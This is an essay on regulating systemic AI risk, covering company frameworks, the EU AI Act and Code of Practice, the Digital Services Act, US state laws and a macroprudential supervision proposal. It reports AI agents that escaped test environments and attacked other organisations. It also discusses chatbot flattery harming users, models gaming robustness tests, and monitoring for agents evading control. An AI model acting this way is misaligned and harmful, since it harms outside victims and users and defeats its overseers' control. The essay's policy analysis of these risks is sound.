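One reply is that someone has to make decisions about AI models before regulation catches up. A developer with a finished model must release it, restrict it or hold it back, and each choice affects people who had no say. If the company declines to set a limit because it lacks the authority, the decision falls to whoever is in charge of the launch, not to the public. AI Frontiers therefore treats company risk management as a stopgap until regulation catches up, and as a complement to regulation afterwards. Governments have limited standing too, since a US agency answers to American voters but people in Kenya and Indonesia use the same models.

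Companies can partly make up for their lack of standing. They can publish their limits and the reasons for them, or consult panels that include members of the public, a proposal that Ziosi and colleagues mention. Koessler and colleagues point out that crossing a risk threshold need not mean stopping, and could instead oblige the company to notify an outside body. This would suit risks to employment, where holding back a model achieves little. A developer that found its customers replacing trainees on a large scale could be required to tell the labour ministry, which has more options than the developer.

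The need for an interim decision is a good defence of choices that a company can reverse next month, but a weaker defence of irreversible ones. Once a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, neither the company nor a later government can take it back.

### The sociotechnical critique

Some researchers take a sociotechnical view, in which harm comes from a system that includes people, organisations and laws as well as software. They think risk management goes wrong at the start if people look for the risk inside the model, because a company can make its own component safer without reducing the harm. One of their comparisons is with New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the authorities treated the broken levees as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better levees do not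 repair, had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

If-then commitments start with a dangerous capability and an analysis of how it might lead to harm. The sociotechnical approach instead starts with a harm and involves tracing how people and technology produce it together, then looking for the best places to intervene.

Sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent are a good example. A developer can train its model to refuse to create them. A company that compiles training data can remove existing images once for every developer that uses the data. Payment firms can stop serving websites that sell such images, and search engines can remove copies from their results. Charities that work with victims can help these companies recognise the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images when a victim reports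 them. Several of these measures don't involve the model, and no single company could carry them all out.

The critique leads to four recommendations:

- Policymakers should map the people, organisations and technology that contribute to a particular harm.
- Deployers should assess the specific uses to which they put AI, and should not have to assess systemic risks.
- Regulators should rely less on companies that work alone, and should require or encourage them to involve outside experts and affected groups.
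- Governments and companies should pay for the testing facilities and independent expertise that this requires.

The recommendation about deployers divides the work sensibly. A hospital knows which patients its AI system sorts, who checks the results and what staff do when the system stops. It doesn't know how many other hospitals have bought the same system, and a law that made it guess would produce a long document of little use. But the employers in the accounting example assessed their own uses and each found nothing wrong, so this division works only if policymakers draw the map and someone adds the deployers' findings to it.

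Starting with harm also has a drawback, because people can only map harms they have thought of. Testing what a model can do may reveal a danger before anyone has suffered from it. The critics accept that such tests are necessary but object to treating them as sufficient. Their example of abusive images is also an easier case than most systemic risks, because nearly everyone agrees that those images should disappear. A model that replaces trainee accountants also makes accounting cheaper, and people disagree about how much of that change to prevent.

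### The wrong tool or an insufficient one

A crash in AI investments comes closest to justifying the strong conclusion. A developer can limit its own debts, but testing its models and adding safeguards to its products don't affect how much other companies borrow to build data centres. Holding back would do almost nothing to prevent job losses, but a developer can help quite a lot by sharing information, since it knows which tasks customers are handing over. For the hospital outage, it can try an update on a few customers first and restore the old version quickly, though it can't decide how many hospitals depend on it. Company risk management is useful but insufficient in both of these cases.

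It is still a serious worry that a company's risk assessments could give false reassurance. The company can reduce this problem by stating plainly which risks it has left out, and if it stopped doing the assessments, legislators would have less information.

One firm controls much of the risk from the chatbot that tells a billion users what they want to hear. Ziosi and colleagues trace such flattery to training methods that reward a model for answers people approve of, because people often approve of answers that please them. The developer chooses those methods and may also be the only organisation that can see the harm develop. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, spread over many separate chats. Tests of short exchanges can miss a pattern like that, but the developer's records might reveal it.

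Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and its flattery leads 100,000 of them to make a seriously harmful decision each year. The developer retrains the model, which prevents 80% of these cases among the users who stay. A tenth of users miss the flattery and move to a competitor whose chatbot still provides it. If those who leave are no more vulnerable than the rest, the harm falls by 72% (90% × 80%), compared with 2% when one company withdrew its accounting model. Even if half of the vulnerable users left, the harm would fall by 40%.

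A competitor's behaviour is also a weaker excuse for systemic risks than for weapons. Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as damage to users' mental health grow with the number of people exposed, so a second flattering chatbot harms more people rather than just duplicating an existing danger.

Even if the harm spread beyond the users and became systemic, one company would still control much of it because the market is concentrated, which is also what makes shared failures so dangerous. If 50 developers each had 20 million users, retraining one chatbot would protect only a fiftieth as many people as retraining a chatbot with a billion users. But the company with a billion users may not retrain its chatbot, because in the example it would lose a tenth of its users to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

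## Laws that require companies to assess systemic risks

A company that would lose a tenth of its users by retraining a flattering chatbot has little reason to do it unless its competitors must do the same. The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States require companies to assess and manage their own risks but leave the choice of measures largely to them, which legal scholars call management-based regulation. Legislators could ban particular training methods instead, but such a rule would soon be out of date. Under these laws, a company does much the same work as under a voluntary framework, but it can't choose to stop, and an authority can inspect the results.

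American juice producers have worked under a law of this kind since 2002. Each producer studies its own plant, lists hazards such as bacteria on fallen apples, chooses controls such as heating the juice, and records whether they work. Inspectors check the plan and records instead of telling every plant what equipment to buy.

### Why legislators leave the details to companies

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that requiring companies to assess and reduce risks suits AI because developers know far more about their systems than a regulator does, and because the technology and its uses change too fast for detailed rules. For example, if a law bans the use of race in hiring software, a model can still discriminate by relying on postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from checking for this. A duty to look for discrimination and reduce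 it would avoid both problems. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

Studies have found less toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and fewer illnesses after the introduction of food safety planning. This is encouraging, but factories can control their own emissions and juice producers can control the bacteria in their juice, while no AI developer's plan can control how many employers stop hiring trainees. The juice rule also sets a fixed target, requiring producers to cut the most important dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000. The laws on advanced AI set no comparable numerical target.

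Coglianese and Crum suggest two questions for deciding which AI tools need regulation. The first is whether a person doing the same task would need regulation, and the second is what the worst outcome could be. For a bookkeeping model, the worst outcome seems to be a badly wrong set of accounts. Asking these questions would not reveal the loss of training posts, because that harm comes from a model that does its job well for thousands of employers at once.

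### What companies and their assessments miss

Companies may fail to find the risks a regulator cares about even when they try. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, explains that firms become efficient by developing routines that direct people's attention to what matters for the business. The same routines can filter out signs of other dangers, especially when dealing with them would slow the business down. A salesperson at an AI developer who hears that a client no longer needs trainees would probably record it as a success, and the risk team might never learn of it.

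Bamberger's examples come mostly from finance. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management badly underestimated its risks even though two Nobel-winning economists helped lead it, and its failure threatened its lenders. In one survey after the energy company Enron collapsed, 45.9% of corporate directors said their organisations had no formal process for identifying risk, and another 17% were not sure. Fines do little to solve this problem, because managers can't report risks they never notice. Bamberger suggests rules that direct particular people's attention to a risk, more use of outside monitors, and regulators who act partly as teachers.

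Some companies will also know what the law requires and do the minimum. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and write their plans only as a formality.

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski) argues that risk regulation leaves gaps even when companies follow it honestly. It usually assumes that people will use the technology and tries to fix it. It also works best for harms that can be quantified. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not put a number on the risk. Risk regulation can also disguise political choices as technical ones. When American regulators used animal studies to judge how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, they applied a factor of 100, which looked scientific but was largely a decision about how cautious to be. Risk regulation also rarely compensates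 people who suffer harm. Lawsuits do compensate them, and regulators can learn from those cases where the rules have failed.

Kaminski's criticisms apply strongly to the accountants who were never hired. These people are hard to count, and how many lost jobs a society should accept is a political question. Assessing the risk also doesn't compensate graduates who can't find work. The complaint that risk regulation never includes the option of doing without a technology is less convincing for the EU AI Act, which bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring.

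### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks, as EU law defines them; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. Developers can rely on the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. The Commission says that developers that don't rely on the code, such as Meta, which refused to sign it in 2025, must show compliance by other means.

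Signatories must always assess the Code's four specified risks. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The second is loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

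For each of these risks, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It also defines measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. But it sets the criteria itself, and its estimates can be labels such as "moderate". It must justify its choices in a report to the Commission's AI Office, usually by the time the model goes on sale.

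The Code is stricter about who does the work. It calls for clear responsibility at every level, which a company can meet by having a board committee for risk, an executive who monitors risk but doesn't run research or products, and an internal audit function. This improves on the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, which often lacked such arrangements. Companies must also bring in outside evaluators unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they can't find anyone qualified. These rules partly follow Bamberger's recommendations.

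### How the Code treats other risks

The written procedure for finding further risks looks broad. A company starts with five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, economic security, concentration of power and failures in critical sectors. The possible causes it lists include the number of people and businesses that use a model, collusion between models and interactions with other AI systems. The Code therefore mentions much of what earlier sections described.

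The company then keeps the risks that meet the three conditions in the Act's definition. A developer could handle the loss of trainee posts as follows:

1. It puts the loss on its initial list under economic security.
2. It decides whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. It probably is if only those models can do a trainee's whole job, but a developer could argue that older models already do much of the work.
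3. If it keeps the risk, it estimates the size, perhaps as "probability: likely, impact: moderate".
4. It sets a criterion for what is acceptable. For risks outside the specified four, this need not be a capability tier if tiers are unsuitable. The developer might choose to accept the risk as long as it publishes a yearly study of employment.
5. It finds the risk acceptable and sells the model.

The AI Office could object that a yearly study is a poor criterion, but the Code gives no better one. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, making models refuse requests and releasing them in stages, none of which would help trainees much if competitors sold similar models. The second step also gives the developer a reason to drop the risk, because if it kept the risk and found it unacceptable, it would have to reduce it before going ahead or hold the model back.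 However, the developer must describe to the AI Office how it searched for other risks, which makes a careless omission harder to hide.

A developer would probably drop the hospital outage at the second step, since an older model could cause it too. Under the Code, the possibility of chain reactions is only a contributing feature, so it doesn't make up for a missing condition.

Each company also has to judge whether its model's overall risk is acceptable, which could stop it from treating several moderate dangers separately. But this judgment covers only one model, so it leaves out the risk that other developers add.

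### What the duties have produced so far

Published documents suggest that the law has changed companies' lists of risks only slightly. The clearest addition is manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own list but included in its later framework for legal compliance. The Code always requires companies to assess nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI's voluntary framework listed these only as a subject for further research, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

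The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research group METR, is a template that companies can adapt, with detailed tiers for some risks. For instance, a model reaches the first cyber tier if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The August 2025 version left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, with a note that a measurable one was needed. For risks outside the four, it listed criteria for selecting them but gave no worked example. METR doesn't present the template as a recommendation or as sufficient to make risks acceptable. Still, it shows where a company that wants to comply can copy existing practice and where it would have to invent a method.

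Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies look for other risks. The AI Office sees the full reports, but companies must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. An economist who wanted to check a developer's claims about employment would have no right to see the analysis.

### Enforcement since August 2026

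The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first test of this power, which concerns AI agents that got out of test environments and broke into other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations.

In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether any victims were in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of yearly sales, or €1.2 billion for a company with sales of €40 billion.

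The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Commission guidelines quoted by METR support this view, because they treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, long before its release, but guidelines do not bind the courts. If the courts adopt the narrower reading, the Act would largely not apply to models that cause harm before they go on the market, although loss of control could well begin at that stage.

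These cases are relatively easy to start, whatever their outcome. The companies disclosed the incidents themselves, the victims were identifiable, and cyberattacks are among the four specified risks. The Code's reporting deadlines also depend on identifiable events. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A shortage of trainees in a profession develops gradually, so there is no event to start a deadline.

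### The longer record of the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience with a similar law for online platforms. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The first of them had to assess their risks in 2023.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act does not define "systemic risk" but lists four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and security; and health, children and gender-based violence. Companies must consider how the design of their services contributes to these risks, for example through the systems that recommend videos. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective"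 measures in response. Independent auditors, whom the companies pay, check compliance every year. The companies must also publish their assessments, though they may remove confidential parts. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide yearly turnover.

The first large set of assessments became public in late 2024, and the advocacy group CDT Europe and other civil society organisations reviewed them in 2025. They found that platforms paid more attention to what users post than to how design choices create risk. They also found little data for checking whether the countermeasures worked, and little sign that companies had consulted the people affected. These groups campaign for strict enforcement, so their criticism is to be expected, but the Commission made a similar complaint about the online marketplace Temu. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that Temu's assessment relied on general information about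 the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. Test purchases had suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe or otherwise illegal products, including some baby toys.

The law has had more effect where the Commission could point to a particular feature. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU. In a broader case about TikTok's main app, the Commission took two years, until February 2026, to reach a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as endless scrolling.

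Penalties have come even more slowly. X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, in December 2025 for its misleading blue check marks, its poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted data. None of these is a failure to assess or reduce systemic risks. It is much easier to prove that an archive lacks information than that an assessment of risks to public debate is too shallow.

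Even a good assessment under this law covers only one service. Suppose a teenager spends 50 minutes a day on each of five video platforms. Each platform could reasonably conclude that 50 minutes does little harm, even though the teenager watches videos for more than four hours a day in total. The Commission and national regulators publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks, which could reveal such patterns. But Article 35 places the duty to act on each platform separately.

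The comparison with AI is imperfect because a platform controls its own recommendations, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model often sells to other companies that decide how to use it. This suggests that AI developers' assessments will be worse than platforms' at covering harms that depend on how customers use the model, though they may be about as good at covering the design of the developers' own chatbots.

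### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Anthropic supported the law, partly because it leaves developers flexibility and spares smaller companies.

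The words "single incident" exclude nearly every gradual harm. The loss of a million jobs would not qualify, because it would result from many separate decisions and would not be damage to property. Even an outage that killed 60 patients across a hundred hospitals would not qualify if the model had simply stopped working.

Under SB 53, companies that break their own published promises face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, roughly the smallest that the framework requirement covers, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the 3% possible in the EU. The rule may also encourage companies to promise less, because vague promises now carry less legal risk than precise ones.

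New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The Act also creates an office for AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law covers about as narrow a range of harms as California's.

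### Where the laws change what companies do

These laws are most useful when one company controls much of the harm and a regulator can identify what the company did wrong. Cyberattacks that could spread through a shared supplier meet both conditions fairly well. Flattering chatbots do too, since a developer chooses its training methods and the Code lists public mental health among its examples. In the earlier example, a law that made every developer retrain its chatbot would raise the reduction in harm from 72% to 80%, because users could no longer switch to one that still flattered them. The TikTok cases suggest regulators can demand such changes, though perhaps only after years of argument.

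For the hospitals, the laws may require developers to report serious incidents, which can shorten an outage and help others learn from it. They do not address how many hospitals depend on one model. For automated trading, the Code's mention of collusion and interactions gives developers a reason to test several copies of a model together, but no developer can reproduce a market full of competitors' agents. None of the four laws covers a crash in AI investments, as they have no rules on how much companies may borrow to build data centres.

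Job losses are the risk most likely to be documented without changing what a developer does. A developer can describe them accurately, find them acceptable by its own criterion and sell the same model as before. The description might still be useful to someone else. The Code requires each developer to tell the AI Office how people use its model and how it expects them to use it. The Office could ask all developers to report in the same format how many customers hand over whole bookkeeping jobs. But the Code does not require the Office to ask, and the Office has no power over hiring or worker training.

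## Supervision of the system as a whole

The AI Office checks developers one at a time, much as supervisors checked banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Many countries have since added macroprudential supervision, which is public oversight of risk across a whole system rather than the soundness of each firm. A July 2026 proposal would apply the same approach to AI developers.

### Why checking each bank was not enough

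Banks must hold a minimum amount of their own money, called capital, to absorb losses. Days before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, it reported a capital ratio of about 11%, well above the international minimum of 4%. The ratio did not show that many banks held similar mortgage investments, or that they depended on short-term loans that nervous lenders could all stop renewing in the same week.

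As with the leveraged funds described earlier, a rule can make matters worse when every bank obeys it. Suppose a bank has $6 of capital for $100 of loans and the rule requires 8%. The bank can raise another $2 from shareholders or cut its lending to $75. A supervisor who looks only at that bank has no reason to prefer either option. But if every bank cuts its lending, businesses lose a quarter of their credit, some of them fail, and the banks make new losses. In 2009 US regulators avoided this by telling ten large banks to raise fixed amounts of capital, about $75 billion in total, rather than to improve their ratios.

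Supervisors also have to act early. In *This time is different?*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, points out that borrowing builds up and risk moves out of sight before a crisis, while people are still optimistic.

### The tools that followed, and how well they work

Regulators now score each large bank on its size, its complexity, its cross-border business, its links to other institutions and how hard it would be to replace. The highest scorers must hold additional capital of 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

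A second requirement, the countercyclical buffer, rises during lending booms. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, suggests basing it on how far lending, as a share of the economy, exceeds its long-run trend. The buffer is zero up to a gap of two percentage points and reaches 2.5% at a gap of ten. A gap of six would give:

2.5% × (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 1.25%

Supervisors can depart from this guide and can release the buffer in a crisis. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut the buffer rate from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending.

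Joint stress tests examine how firms would react to the same shock and to one another. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England tested how about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds would respond to a simulated market shock over several rounds. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Testing firms individually could not have revealed this.

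Studies find that such tools work but that some of the risk moves to where they don't apply. The economists Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven compared 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. Where governments used macroprudential measures, lending grew more slowly and borrowing from abroad increased. The link with slower lending was weaker in countries with open, highly developed financial systems. Governments tend to tighten the rules during booms, so the comparison may understate how much the measures slow lending.

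Spain provides a cleaner test because a rule introduced in 2000 made banks set money aside in good years and affected some banks more than others. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found that, once the crisis came, an extra percentage point of buffer increased a bank's credit to firms by nine percentage points. Spain still had a severe banking crisis because the buffers were far too small for the losses.

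Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that when regulators in Britain raised the capital requirements of particular banks, those banks lent less. Branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, increased their lending and offset about a third of the reduction. The equivalent in AI would be customers moving from closely supervised developers to models that anyone can download.

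According to a summary by investingLive (2026), Breeden credits the reforms after 2008 with much of the financial system's resilience during the pandemic and later energy crises, but warns that risk has moved to less regulated areas. Governments also heavily supported businesses and households during the pandemic, so the capital rules explain only part of that resilience.

### A macroprudential proposal for AI

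In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts these tools to AI developers. Mehta sees existing safety frameworks as similar to the supervision of single banks, because they judge one model or release at a time. The proposed system has two layers, one for reporting dangers and one for setting safeguards. It covers only AI that developers use inside their own companies, such as research agents. These models are often the most capable, and most rules don't apply until a model is on sale.

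In the reporting layer, company staff, contractors, independent researchers and government testers send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. They report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's goals. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each to a group of experts on that type of danger. Each group has decided in advance what to do in an emergency, such as cutting a model off from the network.

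The coordinator also looks for patterns across companies. If someone finds a trick that makes one developer's agent ignore its safety rules, that developer can fix it. If the same trick works on another developer's agent within a set period, it triggers an alert because the cause may be something the developers share, such as training data, software tools or a cloud provider. Several developers crossing a danger threshold in the same period also triggers an alert.

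The safeguards layer gives each model three scores. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, with 1 given to the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours measure how long experts have tried to make the model misbehave, and hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

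Mehta works through an invented model that about 400 researchers use at one company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give a score of 3.15 × 10^25, below the start of the top risk tier at 5 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85, and reach could be 0.25. The system uses these upper values, which makes secrecy costly:

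3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The model is therefore in the top tier, where it needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. It has 588.

| Testers | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
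| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The government institute could make up the missing 412 hours in 412 hours of work if it had full access to the model, but would need 1,030 hours with its present access. The formula thus gives companies a reason to grant outsiders more access. The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the 0.75 required for the top tier. The company would have to isolate the model more strictly, stop it from writing to software that feeds into products, add no new users or tools, and let independent experts evaluate it.

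The proposal also sorts companies into tiers. A "Systemically Important AI Institution" is a company whose failure would have serious consequences for the rest of the industry, because of its models' capabilities, its computing power or how many others build on its products. It would face stricter requirements for all its models, while small and open-source projects would have little paperwork. Unlike the rules for banks, the proposal has no scoring formula for assigning tiers, which leaves the regulator a lot of discretion.

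Requirements would also tighten when AI progress speeds up and relax when it slows. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the top companies' combined Compute-at-Risk is growing, how AI agents score on tests, and whether any model has crossed a danger threshold. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose how. If a single model crossed a danger threshold, its controls could tighten at once.

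A weakness of the index is that it scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader. If every company doubled its models' reach in a year, their reach scores would stay the same. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage, but it can hide growth that all companies share, just as a rising baseline hides growth in marginal risk. The compute figures and the tests of agents would show some of that growth.

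Nobody has tried the system yet, and the thresholds and weights in the example are illustrative. Mehta proposes to test the system with simulated emergencies, such as an insider stealing a model, and to compare response times with and without it. It would start as a voluntary pilot because neither of the two US agencies Mehta suggests as coordinators can require companies to report AI incidents.

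### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank capital absorbs losses dollar for dollar, whichever loan goes bad, whereas testing an AI model may make harm less likely but does not absorb any harm that occurs. Supervisors can also add up dollars across banks and know what the total means. But a huge, isolated AI model can have the same Compute-at-Risk as a small one in use everywhere, and there is no evidence that the two are equally dangerous.

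Bank supervisors could also learn from many past crises. Economists recommended the lending gap as a guide because it had risen before banking crises in many countries. AI has no comparable history, so nobody knows whether a jump in Compute-at-Risk would precede a disaster.

Banks found ways around capital rules by choosing assumptions that made their assets look safer. When a bank estimates its own risk-weighted assets, the latest Basel standards count them as at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta wants a similar check on AI developers, who would publish their own scores next to scores from a standard method. A developer could still train a model to do well on the robustness tests.

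Mehta acknowledges several other differences between finance and AI. Investors constantly reassess how risky a bank is, but no market does this for a developer's models. Lending booms last for years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks. A central bank can lend to a financial system in trouble, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta also concedes that ratios and tiers might give false assurance by looking rigorous, but replies that the pilot would test the scores before anyone relies on them.

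That is a good reason to run a pilot, but it also means the scores are not ready for binding rules. The reporting layer is more promising because it depends less on the comparison with banks. An authority doesn't need a common unit of risk to notice that one attack works on three developers' models. However, neither layer would record how many trainees employers hire or how many hospitals use the same model. A supervisor of those risks would need payroll records and supplier lists.

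### Oversight of shared suppliers

EU financial supervisors already collect lists of financial firms' technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of these suppliers, including important subcontractors. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that would be hard to replace and whose failure would disrupt many firms. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

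The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and penalise them for withholding information, but can only recommend changes to how they operate. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. DORA lets an authority find out how many firms depend on one supplier, though it doesn't limit the number. Nobody can easily get the same information for the ten hospitals.

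British regulators have stronger powers and can write binding rules for critical suppliers, but only after the Treasury designates them. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any and accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank of England disagreed and said it was running scenarios and simulations, including some of herding by AI traders, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

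In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. She asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an attack, as banks can under a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. The hospitals could make similar plans. If they all lost the same AI system, a neighbouring region with a different one could help sort their patients, provided the two systems did not depend on the same cloud company.

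### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Breeden also suggests exploring market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. She notes that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. By September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

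US stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7% in a day, and again if it falls by 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The AI traders in Wang and Saxena's simulation started from a 9.2% fall, so a real US market would have paused before they made the fall worse.

A trading pause gives people time to find out what their agents are doing, but agents that follow the same selling rule may start selling again as soon as trading resumes. Traders may also hurry to sell before a halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market twice in four days. A switch that stopped only AI agents would also remove any that were buying. Regulators would need to know which agents were selling, and simulations with a realistic mix of agents could help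 them prepare.

### Competition, tax and labour policy

Competition authorities can block a merger that would leave hospitals with a single AI supplier, and governments can make it easier to change suppliers. These measures help with outages but less with shared errors, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They may also make it harder for any developer to hold back, because customers can leave more easily.

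Tax policy affects how much companies borrow. Many countries let companies deduct interest from taxable profits, within limits, but not dividends, which makes debt cheaper than equity. In the earlier example, investors borrowed $700 billion to build data centres. At an interest rate of 6% and a tax rate of 21%, the full deduction would save their companies $8.8 billion a year. Reducing the deduction would discourage borrowing and so make a crash in AI investments less dangerous, although data centres would cost more to finance. Breeden reports that large technology companies had paid for most AI infrastructure from their own cash flows and equity up to April 2026, but that debt was rising rapidly. A change made soon could therefore still affect much of the borrowing.

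Labour policy can change the incentives of all employers at once. Suppose a trainee accountant costs a firm $20,000 a year more than an AI model that does the same work. A firm that keeps its trainees is at a disadvantage. But if every firm pays into a fund that gives employers $20,000 a year per trainee, no firm gains by replacing its trainees. Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their payroll to support apprenticeships since 2017. Preserving 10,000 trainee posts this way would cost $200 million a year, and the government would have to guess how many experienced accountants the country will need in ten years.

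Developers can support such policies but can't carry them out. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes tax and macroeconomic policy among the areas that need government action.

### Why developers may need the government to coordinate

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for developers to cooperate on a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026).

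US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They object to companies replacing competition with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer argues that safety would suffer if profit-making companies controlled it through such agreements.

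Slowing down alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, so it may be willing to wait only if it knows that its competitors will too. Discussing this with them creates a legal risk, and if their agreement were illegal, a court would not enforce it against a company that broke it. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. A law could require the same delay of all developers and let an authority check that they comply.

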